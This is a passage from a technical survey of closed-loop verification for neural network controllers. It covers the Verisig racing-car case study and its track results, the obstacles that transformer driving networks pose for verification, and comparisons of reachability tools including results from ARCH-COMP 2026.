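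A Taylor expansion does no better here. The function rises from nearly −1 to nearly 1 in a narrow region around c = 0, and its Taylor series at zero converges only for c within about 0.003 of zero. The range of ±0.1 is some thirty times wider, so adding terms makes the error bound worse. The sigmoid's series at zero also has a limited range, but it converges out to π. Real layers normalise hundreds of values, and the true spread of those values is rarely close to zero, but a loose bound from earlier layers can still include a spread of zero, and the verifier then has to cover that case.

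Attention adds products. In simplified form, a position i computes a score for every position j by multiplying two lists of numbers, both of which depend on the image. Softmax turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into positive weights that sum to 1:

w_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …).

The output is the sum of the products w_j v_j, where the values v_j depend on the image too.

In a fully connected layer, every multiplication has a fixed weight on one side. If a quantity has an error of ±0.1, multiplying it by a weight of 10 gives an error of ±1. Now suppose both factors are uncertain. For two Taylor models with polynomials p₁ and p₂ and error intervals I₁ and I₂, Ivanov and colleagues give the error interval of the product as

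range(p₁) · I₂ + range(p₂) · I₁ + I₁ · I₂.

If both polynomials have absolute values up to 10 and both errors are ±0.1, the product has an error of ±2.01. Multiplying the polynomials also adds their degrees. To keep the formula from growing at each layer, a tool has to drop the higher-degree terms and account for them in the error interval.

The verifier also has to account for the weights summing to 1. If two positions both have the value 10 and each weight is between 0.4 and 0.6, the output is always 10, but bounding each weight separately gives a range from 8 to 12.

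The final obstacle is size. A 512×512 image cut into patches of 16×16 pixels has 1,024 patches, so a single attention head (one of several sets of weights that a layer computes in parallel) has more than a million scores. In 2018, Ivanov and colleagues suggested using sigmoid networks to approximate networks with other activation functions, with a bound on the difference. Replacing only the GELUs in a transformer this way would not change its products, normalisation or size. A sigmoid network that imitated the whole transformer would probably also have to be very large.

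### Networks in current vehicles

Recent driving networks combine most of the operations in the table. The Robotaxi Working Group of the Autoware Foundation, which develops open-source driving software, describes one such network in *AutoE2E* (2026). The network takes images from six cameras, a map and a planned route, and outputs acceleration and path curvature for the next 6.4 seconds. It has 79.9 million parameters, and the group presents it as a compact design, orders of magnitude smaller than planners built on language models. It is still about 14,000 times as large as the racing car's controller with 21 LiDAR rays and two layers of 64 neurons, which has 5,633 parameters.

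The camera images first go through a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, ReLU activations, batch normalisation, max pooling and residual connections. For one 512×512 image, the first layer of a standard ResNet-50 has 4.2 million outputs. *AutoE2E* processes six views at eight points in time, so its first layer produces about 200 million outputs in total.

A transformer then combines the views into a map of the surroundings seen from above, with 300 × 200 cells. Each of its six layers has three layer normalisations and a fully connected network with 512 hidden neurons. Verisig could probably handle one copy of this network, but the transformer applies it at all 60,000 cells, which adds up to 30.7 million hidden neurons per layer.

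Ordinary attention between all pairs of cells would take too much computation even for driving, so *AutoE2E* uses deformable attention. For each cell, the network computes a few positions and estimates the values there by blending those of the nearest cells. This saves a great deal of computing time but makes verification harder. The positions depend on the image, so if a position is uncertain, the verifier has to consider every cell where it might land. The blended value also has a kink wherever a position crosses from one group of cells to the next.

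The last part of the network, the planner, is a gated recurrent unit, which uses sigmoid and tanh. Verisig has error bounds for both functions, but the unit also multiplies its sigmoid outputs by its memory and uses deformable attention to read from the map at each of the 64 future steps. The plant model, which is outside the network, contains a ReLU because its formula for turning accelerations into speeds uses max(·, 0) to keep the car from rolling backwards.

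*AutoE2E* is a research release, and the group says it has not yet demonstrated validated closed-loop driving, but its building blocks are common. *BeyondSight* (2026) also starts with a ResNet-50 and six cameras, at 704×256 pixels. A six-layer transformer then uses 900 queries to look for objects. Five of its layers compare the queries with up to 600 objects from earlier frames, using eight attention heads, so each comparison can involve up to 4.3 million attention weights. *A Unified Candidate Set with Scene-Adaptive Refinement via Diffusion* (2026) uses the smaller ResNet-34 on three forward-facing camera views and a LiDAR scan.

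The problem remains with LiDAR when the network has to recognise objects. *Autoware in Construction* (Otsuki, Emmey et al., 2026) describes large dump trucks that run Autoware. Autoware's standard LiDAR detector, CenterPoint, sorts the laser points into a grid and runs a convolutional network over it to recognise cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians.

The trucks also need processing steps that are not neural networks. Dust clouds reflect laser light weakly, so the software flags every point whose intensity falls below a threshold set for that sensor. It then identifies the ground points and removes the flagged points that are not among them. A tiny change in intensity can therefore determine whether a point reaches the detector. A closed-loop proof would have to cover these jumps as well as the network.

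*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, by Watson, Alur (also a co-author of Verisig) and colleagues (2025), studies an experimental system that guides aircraft along taxiways with TaxiNet, a perception network from Boeing. They describe perception networks as having millions or billions of parameters, while network verification in general works only at modest sizes. They replaced TaxiNet with statistics on how often its estimates were right or wrong.

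Verisig could still be useful in a vehicle that separates perception from control, because the controller may be a small network with few inputs. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the industry as moving away from this design and reports that, by 2024–2025, networks trained end to end on data from large fleets had begun to outperform modular systems. A fully end-to-end system has no separate controller to verify, so a proof about the steering has to include the convolutional and attention layers.

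## What the racing-car study proved and what happened on the track

The F1/10 racing car is also an end-to-end system, because a single network turns laser distances into steering angles, but that network is small enough for Verisig. Ivanov and colleagues used the car to find Verisig's limits. They trained sixteen controllers, tried to verify each one, and drove twelve of them in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the modelled one. They could not compare Verisig with other tools, because none of the others could express the LiDAR model.

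The study's October 2019 preprint reports that eight of the sixteen proofs finished, while the April 2020 conference paper reports eleven. The version you use therefore affects which controllers count as verified when you compare the proofs with the results on the track.

### The hallway as four formulas

The car's equations of motion are a bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel. The team fitted the constants to the real car and left out the slip angle because most tools could not handle the inverse tangent in its formula. From a standstill, the modelled car reaches about 1.9 metres per second after one second and 2.3 after two. In seven seconds it covers roughly 15 metres, enough to get around the corner and about halfway down the next hallway. Bicycle models are reasonably accurate below 5 metres per second. The real car can reach 40 miles per hour, or about 18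 metres per second, so the proofs apply only to slow driving.

The LiDAR model needs more care. A ray leaves the car at a fixed angle α from the car's heading θ, so it points in the direction θ + α relative to the hallway. Zero is straight ahead and negative angles are to the right. Near a right-hand corner the ray can hit four walls, at perpendicular distances d_r, d_b, d_t and d_l. If θ_r is the direction of the inside corner and θ_l that of the outside corner, the measured distance is:

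- d_r / cos(90° + θ + α) if θ + α ≤ θ_r, when the ray hits the right wall of the first hallway
- d_b / cos(180° + θ + α) if θ_r < θ + α ≤ −90°, when it hits the near wall of the second hallway
- d_t / cos(θ + α) if −90° < θ + α ≤ θ_l, when it hits the far wall of the second hallway
- d_l / cos(90° − θ − α) if θ_l < θ + α, when it hits the left wall of the first hallway

Away from the corner, fewer walls are within range and some of the cases no longer apply. The team capped readings at 5 metres because its sensor was unreliable beyond that. A hardware problem also limited the team to the middle 230 degrees of the scan.

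Dividing by a cosine magnifies uncertainty in the car's heading when a ray runs nearly parallel to a wall. Suppose the wall is 0.75 m away. A ray 10 degrees off the perpendicular measures about 0.76 m, and turning the car by one degree changes this by 2 or 3 millimetres. A ray 80 degrees off the perpendicular measures 4.32 m, and the same turn can increase it to 4.79 m. One degree of uncertainty in the heading can therefore become nearly half a metre of uncertainty in one of the network's inputs.

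The corners cause a different problem. If the computed set of positions and headings is wide enough for a ray to pass on either side of a corner, two of the formulas may apply, and Verisig has to follow both. Each formula gives the network different inputs, so the steering and later states also differ. Two such rays at different corners can produce four paths, and each path can split again at the next control step. Ivanov and colleagues say the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of rays.

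A denser scan is much harder to verify because more of its rays fall where the direction of a corner is uncertain. With 21 rays over 230 degrees, neighbouring rays are 11.5 degrees apart. If the corner's direction is uncertain by one degree, the chance that a ray falls within that degree is about one in eleven. The full scan of 1,081 rays has a ray every quarter of a degree, so about four rays fall within it every time.

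### Training for smooth steering

The team trained the networks by reinforcement learning, in which a controller drives a simulated car and training adjusts it to collect more reward. They used two algorithms, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) and TD3 (twin delayed DDPG). Both train a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward an action will eventually bring, and use its predictions to improve the controller. TD3 has two critics, which makes training more stable. The critics are not needed after training, so the verifier only has to analyze the controller. The team also tried a third algorithm but could not train a good controller with it.

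For every step without a crash, the controller received a reward of

r = 10 − 0.05 δ²,

where δ is the steering angle in degrees. A crash cost 100. At the maximum angle of 15 degrees the penalty is 11.25, so steering that hard on a straight earned less than nothing. The purpose was to get smooth steering, which is easier to verify. The team switched the penalty off in turns, because otherwise training could settle on a poor solution.

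All the networks had two hidden layers with tanh activations and either 64 or 128 neurons per layer. The team trained twelve controllers on scans of 21 rays, three for each combination of algorithm and network size. The other four, all trained with TD3, took 41 or 61 rays.

### Which proofs finished

For each controller, the team first cut the 20 cm starting strip into 40 pieces of 0.5 cm. If the computed sets grew too large to prove safety, it tried pieces of 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm. It gave up on a controller when the 0.1 cm pieces had run for ten hours. The times and path counts here are those of Ivanov and colleagues in the conference paper, averaged over the pieces for each controller:

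| Rays | Training | Neurons per layer | Finished, preprint | Finished, conference paper | Hours per piece | Paths per piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | DDPG | 64 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1.1–1.6 | 1.3–2.0 |
| 21 | DDPG | 128 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 4.5–4.7 | 1.5–2.1 |
| 21 | TD3 | 64 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.3–2.4 | 2.2–2.8 |
| 21 | TD3 | 128 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3.8–6.4 | 1.8–3.0 |
| 41 | TD3 | 64 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
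| 41 | TD3 | 128 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | – | – |
| 61 | TD3 | 64 and 128 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | – | – |

All three additional proofs in the conference paper are for networks with 128 neurons per layer. The preprint's times for networks of that size look odd because it lists 197 and 355 seconds per piece for the two TD3 networks that Verisig finished, less than for any TD3 network half as wide. The conference paper gives 4,336 and 4,059 seconds for the same two networks, which is easier to believe.

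With 41 rays, Verisig had not finished two of the 100 pieces after 24 hours, when the team stopped it, so 4 millimetres of the starting strip remain unproved. Verisig could handle 128 neurons per layer or, apart from those two pieces, 41 rays, but it failed when a network had both. A full scan has 26 times as many rays as the largest scan it could handle.

Multiplying the average time per piece by the number of pieces gives the total processor time. The quickest of the TD3 proofs in the conference paper took about two days, the slowest nearly eleven, and the 41-ray proof almost fourteen. The team's 80-core machine could run many pieces at once, so the waiting times were much shorter.

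Ivanov and colleagues put the neural network's share of this time at roughly 10% in the preprint. In the conference paper, it comes to between 17% and 20% for the networks with 128 neurons per layer. Most of the rest went on the car and especially on the LiDAR model. So even a verifier that processed any kind of network instantly would have taken at least four fifths as long on this benchmark.

A controller's size also didn't reliably predict whether a proof would finish. The tool couldn't finish a proof for one DDPG controller with 64 neurons per layer in either version, but it could for TD3 controllers with 128. This may be because some of the DDPG controllers, in the team's simulations, took the car along very different routes from nearly identical starting points, which makes the reachable sets spread quickly. The TD3 controllers the team plotted steered much more consistently.

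A finished proof covers a fairly narrow set of starting states. The 2020 journal article by Ivanov and colleagues, which uses one of these controllers, gives a range only for the car's sideways starting position. The proof also covers only one corner. Extending it to a whole lap would require showing that the car leaves each corner in a state from which it can safely take the next. The team suggested using the repeating structure of the hallways in roughly this way but did not try it.

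### The same controllers on the track

Each of the twelve controllers with 21 rays drove ten runs of seven seconds in two versions of the real hallway. For one version, the team covered most of the reflective surfaces, and for the other it left the hallway as it was. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, which is less strict than the 0.3 m clearance in the proofs. The track results are from the preprint. The middle columns give the size of the pieces for which the proof finished:

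| Controller | Preprint | Conference paper | Safe runs of 10, covered | Safe runs of 10, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG 64, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 0.2 cm | 9 | 0 |
| DDPG 64, no. 2 | 0.2 cm | 0.5 cm | 9 | 2 |
| DDPG 64, no. 3 | unfinished | unfinished | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG 128, no. 1 | unfinished | 0.2 cm | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG 128, no. 2 | unfinished | 0.2 cm | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG 128, no. 3 | unfinished | unfinished | 9 | 0 |
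| TD3 64, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 0.5 cm | 8 | 9 |
| TD3 64, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 0.5 cm | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 64, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 0.5 cm | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 128, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 0.5 cm | 9 | 9 |
| TD3 128, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 0.5 cm | 9 | 9 |
| TD3 128, no. 3 | tool crashed | 0.5 cm | 9 | 9 |

With the reflective surfaces covered, about 90% of all runs were safe, and the crashes were spread fairly evenly across the controllers. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that their LiDAR formulas work well as long as no rays bounce away, and that a successful proof is "strongly correlated with safe performance".

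The first conclusion is reasonable. The second is hard to get from the table, because a correlation would require the unverified controllers to do worse, and they did not. Adding up the runs by the preprint's own verification results gives:

| Controllers | Safe runs, covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| 6 trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
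| 6 trained with DDPG | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |

In the covered hallway, 91% of the runs with a verified controller were safe, as were 90% of those with an unverified one. Using the conference paper's list of finished proofs, and assuming that the controllers' numbering did not change, 90 of 100 verified runs and 19 of 20 unverified runs were safe. The similarity is not very surprising, since a controller with an unfinished proof may still be safe. The covered-hallway results do support the claim that controllers trained in an accurate model mostly drive safely where the model holds.

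In the uncovered hallway, the verified controllers did somewhat better, with 67% of runs safe against 58% for the unverified ones. The training algorithm accounts for the difference. Most of the verified controllers were trained with TD3, and all six TD3 controllers, including the one that crashed the tool, were safe in nine runs out of ten. Among the DDPG controllers, the two that the preprint lists as verified were safe in 2 of 20 runs, while the four unverified ones were safe in 20 of 40. Using the conference paper's list, the counts are 14 of 40 for the verified controllers and 8 of 20 for the unverified. In these runs, the training algorithm was a far better predictor of safety than whether a controller had been verified.

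The size of the pieces might have been a better clue. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network that needs smaller pieces may be less robust to disturbed inputs. In the preprint, the five controllers verified with 0.5 cm pieces were safe in 45 of 50 uncovered runs, while the two that needed 0.2 cm pieces were safe in 2 of 20. The pattern is weaker in the conference paper, where DDPG 64 no. 2, which crashed in eight of its ten runs, also passes with 0.5 cm pieces, and DDPG 128 no. 1, which was safe in eight, needs 0.2 cm pieces.

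### What a reflected ray does

DDPG 64 no. 1 has a finished proof in both versions of the study, but it crashed in every run in the uncovered hallway. These results are consistent because the proof assumes that every ray follows one of the four formulas, and some rays in the real hallway did not.

A laser ray that hits a reflective surface can bounce away instead of returning to the sensor, which then registers nothing in that direction. A wall one metre away shows up as a gap with a reading of 5 metres. This error is especially harmful near a corner, because the network has learned to steer by long readings, which normally mark the opening of the next hallway. Covering the surfaces removed most of these faults, and the team attributes the remaining crashes to the ones that were left.

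The team tested this explanation in simulation by removing five random rays around the turn, a pattern it had seen in a scan from a crash. It repeated this for four of the controllers:

| Controller | Safe in simulation with five rays missing | Safe on the uncovered track |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG 64, no. 1 | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG 128, no. 2 | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3 64, no. 1 | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 128, no. 1 | 83% | 9 of 10 |

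The simulation ranked the controllers in much the same order as the track did, which is good evidence that missing rays caused the crashes. An obvious remedy, then, was to train with missing rays from the start. The team tried this, but neither algorithm produced a controller that could cope with them.

A later study suggests that even a controller's safety margin under ideal conditions is a poor guide to how it handles faulty rays. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) trained six more controllers for the same turn, three with each algorithm. They simulated 50,000 runs per controller with each of three LiDAR models, one nearly ideal, one with five rays missing, and one learned from the real scans. For each run they recorded the smallest margin by which the car kept its permitted distance from the wall, and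 they estimated the margin that 90% of the runs achieve.

With nearly ideal LiDAR, that margin was positive for all six controllers, between about 4 and 9 centimetres. With either kind of faulty LiDAR, it was negative for all six. Cleaveland and colleagues found "little correlation" between the rankings under ideal and faulty LiDAR. The controller that ranked first under ideal conditions came last with the learned LiDAR model, and the one that ranked fifth came first. The three TD3 controllers were the top three with the learned model, as you would expect from the track results.

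This is a statistical estimate from simulated runs, so it proves nothing about other runs. It may still be more useful than a proof under ideal conditions for choosing between controllers, because the simulations can include the faults that caused the crashes.

### Later proofs for the same turn

Later versions of Verisig made the proof faster but did not extend it to more rays. The 2020 journal article and the Verisig 2.0 paper both use 21 rays and a network with 64 neurons per layer. The article splits the starting strip into 40 pieces. The proof time still varies drastically from piece to piece because some starting positions lead to more ambiguous rays than others.

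Parallel processing in Verisig 2.0 provides a second check on which part of the verification is slow. In tests by Ivanov and colleagues, using 40 cores instead of one cut the time for the wide Mountain Car network by 71%, but for a piece of the racing-car problem by only 7%. Processing neurons in parallel does not speed up the calculations for the car and LiDAR models, which are the slow part.

The problem was hard even to express in other verifiers. Ivanov and colleagues note in the journal article that NNV, a tool that computes reachable sets for both network and plant, accepted only plants without jumps. It therefore could not represent a ray that moves from one wall to another. The MILP method, which the team had implemented for comparison, would have lost the connection between the inputs, as it did in the cruise-control problem. All 21 distances depend on the same position and heading,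 so most of the scans the method would have to consider are impossible in any hallway.

The most ambitious proof on this benchmark accounts for the reflected rays. In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) added a learned model of which rays go missing and placed a small network between the sensor and the controller to restore them. They then used Verisig to prove that the car gets around the corner safely when starting anywhere in the same 20 cm strip.

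The verification took about 2.8 years of processor time. Waite and colleagues had to cut the strip into 8,236 pieces with an average width of about 0.024 millimetres, thinner than a human hair, and each piece took three hours on average. For the same controller without reflections, the times in the 2019 preprint add up to less than four days, though on a different machine. Whenever the computed set left it open whether a ray was missing, Verisig had to follow both possibilities, which led to almost seven paths per piece. The networks now took 42% of the time because there were three of them in the loop.

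The controller in this proof was TD3 64 no. 2, which had been safe in nine of ten runs in the uncovered hallway without any help. A proof for one of the DDPG controllers that kept crashing would have been a harder test of the method. Waite and colleagues describe all four old controllers they used as already verified, but two of them, DDPG 64 no. 3 and DDPG 128 no. 3, have no finished proof in either version of the case study. This does not affect the new proof, because TD3 64 no. 2 passed in both versions. Waite and colleagues left it to future work to test whether the verification helps on a real car.

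## Closed-loop verifiers that also accept non-smooth networks

Every racing-car controller had tanh activations because Verisig needs smooth functions. Several other closed-loop verifiers bound each activation function directly over the range of inputs it can receive, which requires only that the function be continuous, as ReLU is. These tools differ in the shape of the bounds and in how much of the dependence between the state and the command they keep when they pass the network's output back to the plant.

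### One ReLU neuron, two enclosures

Suppose a system has one state x, which starts between −1 and 1, and a controller with one ReLU neuron, y = max(0, 2x + 1). The neuron's input z = 2x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, a range that includes the ReLU's kink at zero. In one control step the state changes from x to x − 0.25y. The true range of the new state is −1 to 0.25.

JuliaReach, a set of verification libraries written in the Julia programming language, encloses the neuron between two parallel lines, as in the earlier straight-line enclosure of ReLU. The upper line is 0.75z + 0.75 and the lower line is 0.75z, so the line halfway between them is 0.75z + 0.375, with an error of ±0.375. In general, for inputs from l to u with l < 0 < u, the slope is u/(u − l) and the error is ±u|l|/(2(u − l)).

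POLAR-Express, the tool by Wang and colleagues, uses Bernstein polynomials, which blend the values of a function at evenly spaced points. With degree 2, the points here are −1, 1 and 3, where ReLU equals 0, 1 and 3. Writing t = (z + 1)/4, so that t runs from 0 to 1, the polynomial is

0 · (1 − t)² + 1 · 2t(1 − t) + 3 · t² = 2t + t².

The Bernstein polynomial of a convex function never falls below the function. For ReLU, the gap is largest at the kink (t = 1/4), where ReLU is 0 and the polynomial is 0.5625. The tool moves the polynomial down by half this gap, which leaves an error of about ±0.28.

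| Treatment of the neuron | Formula for y | Error in y | Computed range of the new state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | max(0, 2x + 1) | none | −1 to 0.25 |
| Range only | none, just 0 to 3 | – | −1.75 to 1 |
| Parallel lines | 1.5x + 1.125 | ±0.375 | −1 to 0.44 |
| Bernstein, degree 2 | 0.25x² + 1.5x + 0.97 | ±0.28 | −1 to 0.39 |

The last column assumes that the tool still has the formula for y when it gets to the plant. In the second row, the tool passes on only the range from 0 to 3. That range is exactly right for y, but the resulting set is more than twice as wide as the true one. In this example, keeping the formula matters much more than the choice between a line and a curve.

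### How each tool carries the formula

POLAR-Express passes a Taylor model in the variables of the initial state through the network, then passes the resulting Taylor model, in the same variables, to the plant analysis. Verisig 2.0 does the same, but POLAR-Express can use either a Taylor or a Bernstein polynomial for smooth neurons. It combines each polynomial with the incoming Taylor model before choosing between them, because the polynomial that fits the activation function best does not always give the best result. In one example with a sigmoid, Wang and colleagues compared a Taylor polynomial with an error below 0.0002 to a Bernstein polynomial with an error of up to 0.00024. After the combination, the error was about ±0.047 for the Taylor version and ±0.025 for the Bernstein version.

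POLAR-Express also delays putting boxes around errors, because the boxes grow if it computes a new one at every layer. Each layer multiplies the error interval by a matrix, so the tool stores the interval and the matrix separately, multiplies the matrices from layer to layer, and computes a box only at the end. This makes the running time grow with the square of the number of layers rather than linearly. The method helps only with the linear part of each polynomial, so the nonlinear terms still enlarge the error.

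CORA, the tool from Munich, represents sets as polynomial zonotopes. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, define these as a centre plus a sum of terms, each containing one or more factors that range from −1 to 1. Factors written α may appear in many terms, while each factor written β appears in only one. For ReLU, CORA can use the parabola that is flat and equal to zero at the lower end of the input range and equal to u at the upper end. For the example neuron, with x = α, this gives approximately

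y = 0.82 + 1.5α + 0.75α² + 0.26β.

The factor α links y to x, and β represents the approximation error, here ±0.26. (If the midpoint of the input range is zero or negative, CORA's parabola and the degree-2 Bernstein polynomial are the same curve.) CORA then joins the set of commands to the set of states, keeping the shared factors, and analyses the plant with the command held constant until the next control step.

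CORA loses precision when its formulas become too long. Squaring a sum creates a term for every pair of terms, so the number of terms rises with each layer, and CORA has to merge some of them into new independent factors. It also replaces products of α and β with new factors, which it treats as independent of the old ones. In the comparison on ACAS Xu networks, which have six layers, Kochdumper and colleagues used parabolas only in the first two layers and straight lines in the rest.

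JuliaReach follows the plant with Taylor models, but before each pass through the network it encloses the Taylor model in an ordinary zonotope, which has only linear terms. For the example neuron, the zonotope is x = α and y = 1.125 + 1.5α + 0.375β, a parallelogram. This is quick to compute, but according to Kochdumper and colleagues, the tool loses dependencies when it converts Taylor models to zonotopes. When a set is curved, the zonotope also has to cover the empty space inside the curve.

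NNV, the tool that could not express the LiDAR model, uses star sets. A star set is also a centre plus multiples of fixed directions, but the multiples must satisfy linear inequalities. This suits ReLU because the tool can cut the set where a neuron's input crosses zero, and each piece then passes through the neuron exactly. The number of pieces may double with each such neuron, as the number of cases would in Verisig's encoding. Alternatively, the tool can keep one set and enclose ReLU in a triangle. For the example neuron, the triangle is y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ 0.75z + 0.75, and it has half the area of the strip between the parallel lines.

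Early methods of this kind merged the pieces into a single convex set or a box to keep them from multiplying at each step of the closed loop. According to Kochdumper and colleagues, this often caused large over-approximations. When that happens, analyzing the network exactly helps little.

CROWN-Reach comes from the University of Illinois and builds on the open-loop verifier α,β-CROWN. It also bounds each ReLU between two lines, but their slopes may differ. The upper line for the example neuron is again 0.75z + 0.75, while the lower one can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1, and the tool can optimise this slope. For each network output, it combines the bounds of all the neurons into a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the network's inputs. It then computes Taylor models of the plant with Flow* and substitutes them into these functions. Linear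 bounds are loose when the network is strongly nonlinear over a large set, so the tool splits the initial set and processes the pieces in parallel, partly on graphics processors.

immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, avoids following sets step by step. In its simpler method, it writes a differential equation for the lower and upper bound of every state, so that a single simulation of these bounds encloses all trajectories of the original system. The linear bounds for the network go directly into those equations. A newer method replaces the box with a polytope, a set with flat faces, around one central trajectory. For this, immrax requires the upper and lower line to have the same slope, which for a single ReLU gives the same strip as in JuliaReach. The price of its speed is the simple shape of the sets and a change to the problem itself: it assumes that the network updates its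 command continuously instead of at fixed intervals.

### Tests of the handover

In 2020, Ivanov and colleagues compared Verisig with NNV on their cruise-control problem. They tuned both tools to take about the same time, and Verisig produced significantly smaller reachable sets. They thought this was probably because Verisig analyses the network and plant as one system, while NNV analyses them in turn and may add error each time it switches between them. Verisig accepts only smooth networks, so the comparison did not test NNV's star sets on ReLU networks, where they can be exact.

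Wang and colleagues later found the same weakness on a larger scale. They ran seven tools on 29 combinations of plant and network, about half of them with ReLU. POLAR-Express settled all 29, while NNV settled none. They also built a simple combination of α,β-CROWN and Flow* that passes only ranges from the network to the plant. This combination disproved two properties and proved none, although α,β-CROWN is fast and precise when verifying networks alone.

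CROWN-Reach has the same two components, but it inserts one tool's formulas into the other's. In the attitude control problem, a network with three layers of 64 sigmoid neurons turns a rigid body. The simple combination gave no answer after 583 seconds in 2023, while CROWN-Reach proved a problem with the same name and network size in about three seconds in 2026. The times are not comparable because the 2026 machine was much more powerful, but a faster machine alone would not have made the earlier sets smaller.

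Rankings between the tools are less trustworthy. Kochdumper and colleagues concluded that CORA outperformed every other tool, and a year later Wang and colleagues concluded that POLAR-Express did. Both teams used a cruise-control problem with three layers of 20 tanh neurons:

| Tool | Seconds, in the CORA paper | Seconds, in the POLAR-Express paper |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 2 | 3.7 |
| POLAR, or POLAR-Express on one thread | 312 | 4.5 |
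| Verisig 2.0 | 1,512 | 1,980 |

The CORA paper took the other tools' times from their own publications. According to Wang and colleagues, POLAR-Express on one thread is identical to the older POLAR for networks without ReLU, so the same method took 312 seconds in one table and 4.5 in the other. Different machines are unlikely to explain a factor of about 70, so the settings probably matter a lot. In both tables, Verisig 2.0 was hundreds of times slower than CORA on the kind of network Verisig was built for, so the newer tools brought speed as well as ReLU support.

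Wang and colleagues also reported a more serious problem with CORA. For a quadrotor with twelve states, the sets it computed did not contain the simulated trajectories, so they were not over-approximations and cannot support a valid proof.

### The 2026 competition

The best recent comparison comes from ARCH-COMP, an annual event in which developers run their own tools on shared benchmarks and the same server. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for systems with neural network controllers. The four tools that took part were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. Verisig and NNV had competed in earlier years. The twelve benchmarks were the same as in 2025.

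All the controllers are small feedforward networks that receive the plant's state or a few quantities computed from it:

- Cruise control uses five layers of 20 neurons, and the unicycle, a simple model of a car, uses one layer of 500.
- TORA is a cart on a spring, stabilised by a rotating weight. Its ReLU controller has three layers, and the two other controllers have three layers of 20.
- Attitude control and the quadrotor use three layers of 64 sigmoid neurons.
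- The navigation robot uses two layers of 64 ReLU neurons, and spacecraft docking uses two layers of 256 tanh neurons.
- VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, uses nine ReLU networks with five layers of 20 neurons each.

In the table, a number on its own is the proof time in seconds. A dash means the report lists no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
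|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 | – |
| TORA, two other controllers | 2.4 and 4.7 | 5.9 and 7.1 | 0.1 each | 0.04 each |
| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| VerticalCAS | 3 cases proved, 5 disproved | 3 proved, 5 disproved | 2 proved, 2 disproved | – |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | disproved |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | 67 | 825 | – |
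| Double pendulum, more robust controller | disproved | disproved | disproved | – |
| Airplane | disproved | disproved | disproved | – |
| Attitude control | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | unclear |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | unknown | – |
| Navigation, standard training | 412 | 135 | unknown | – |
| Navigation, robust training | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | unknown | – |
| CartPole | 227, for a smaller initial set | unknown | – | – |

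Together, the tools settled ten of the twelve benchmarks, mostly in seconds. The original VerticalCAS question covers every acceleration the pilot may choose, but the tools fixed a single rule for choosing it. The results from CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach never contradicted each other, which is some reassurance after the soundness problem of 2023. CROWN-Reach confirmed CORA's result on the quadrotor, although it needed 1,024 pieces and almost an hour.

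immrax found that the single pendulum violates its specification, while the other three proved that it does not. Both answers can be correct. With continuous updates, the pendulum swings back too slowly to reach the permitted range within half a second, so immrax disproved a property of a slightly different system. For attitude control, its table entry reads "falsified" and the accompanying text reads "verified".

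The navigation benchmark is a good test of what makes a network hard to verify, because its two controllers have the same size and activation functions. One was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. For the other, the developers computed with sets of states during training and adjusted the weights for a whole set at once. CORA verified the second controller about 180 times as fast as the first, and JuliaReach could verify only the second. How a network was trained can therefore matter more than whether it has kinks. In the TORA benchmark, JuliaReach split the initial set into 240 pieces for the ReLU controller and did not split it for the others. This is weaker evidence about kinks, because the ReLU controller also had to stay safe for 20 seconds, while the others had a five-second limit.

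### What stayed unsolved

CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, has only four state variables, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. Each of those 500 passes through the network adds some error, and the quadrotor problem has only a tenth as many. CORA succeeded only after shrinking the initial set to 40% of its width in every dimension, which leaves less than 3% of its volume. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) points out that engineers usually raise the control frequency to improve a system's behavior, but that doing so makes its safety harder to prove.

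Spacecraft docking is difficult to verify because the safety condition permits higher speeds farther from the target, and both speed and distance involve square roots of sums of squares. CORA's reachable set grew uncontrollably, although its simulations looked stable. JuliaReach could prove the property when the range of initial speeds was half as wide. Three tools had solved a smaller docking problem in the 2023 comparison, in which the spacecraft started inside a square two metres wide and the network had two layers of 64 neurons. In the competition, the square is 36 metres wide and the layers have 256 neurons.

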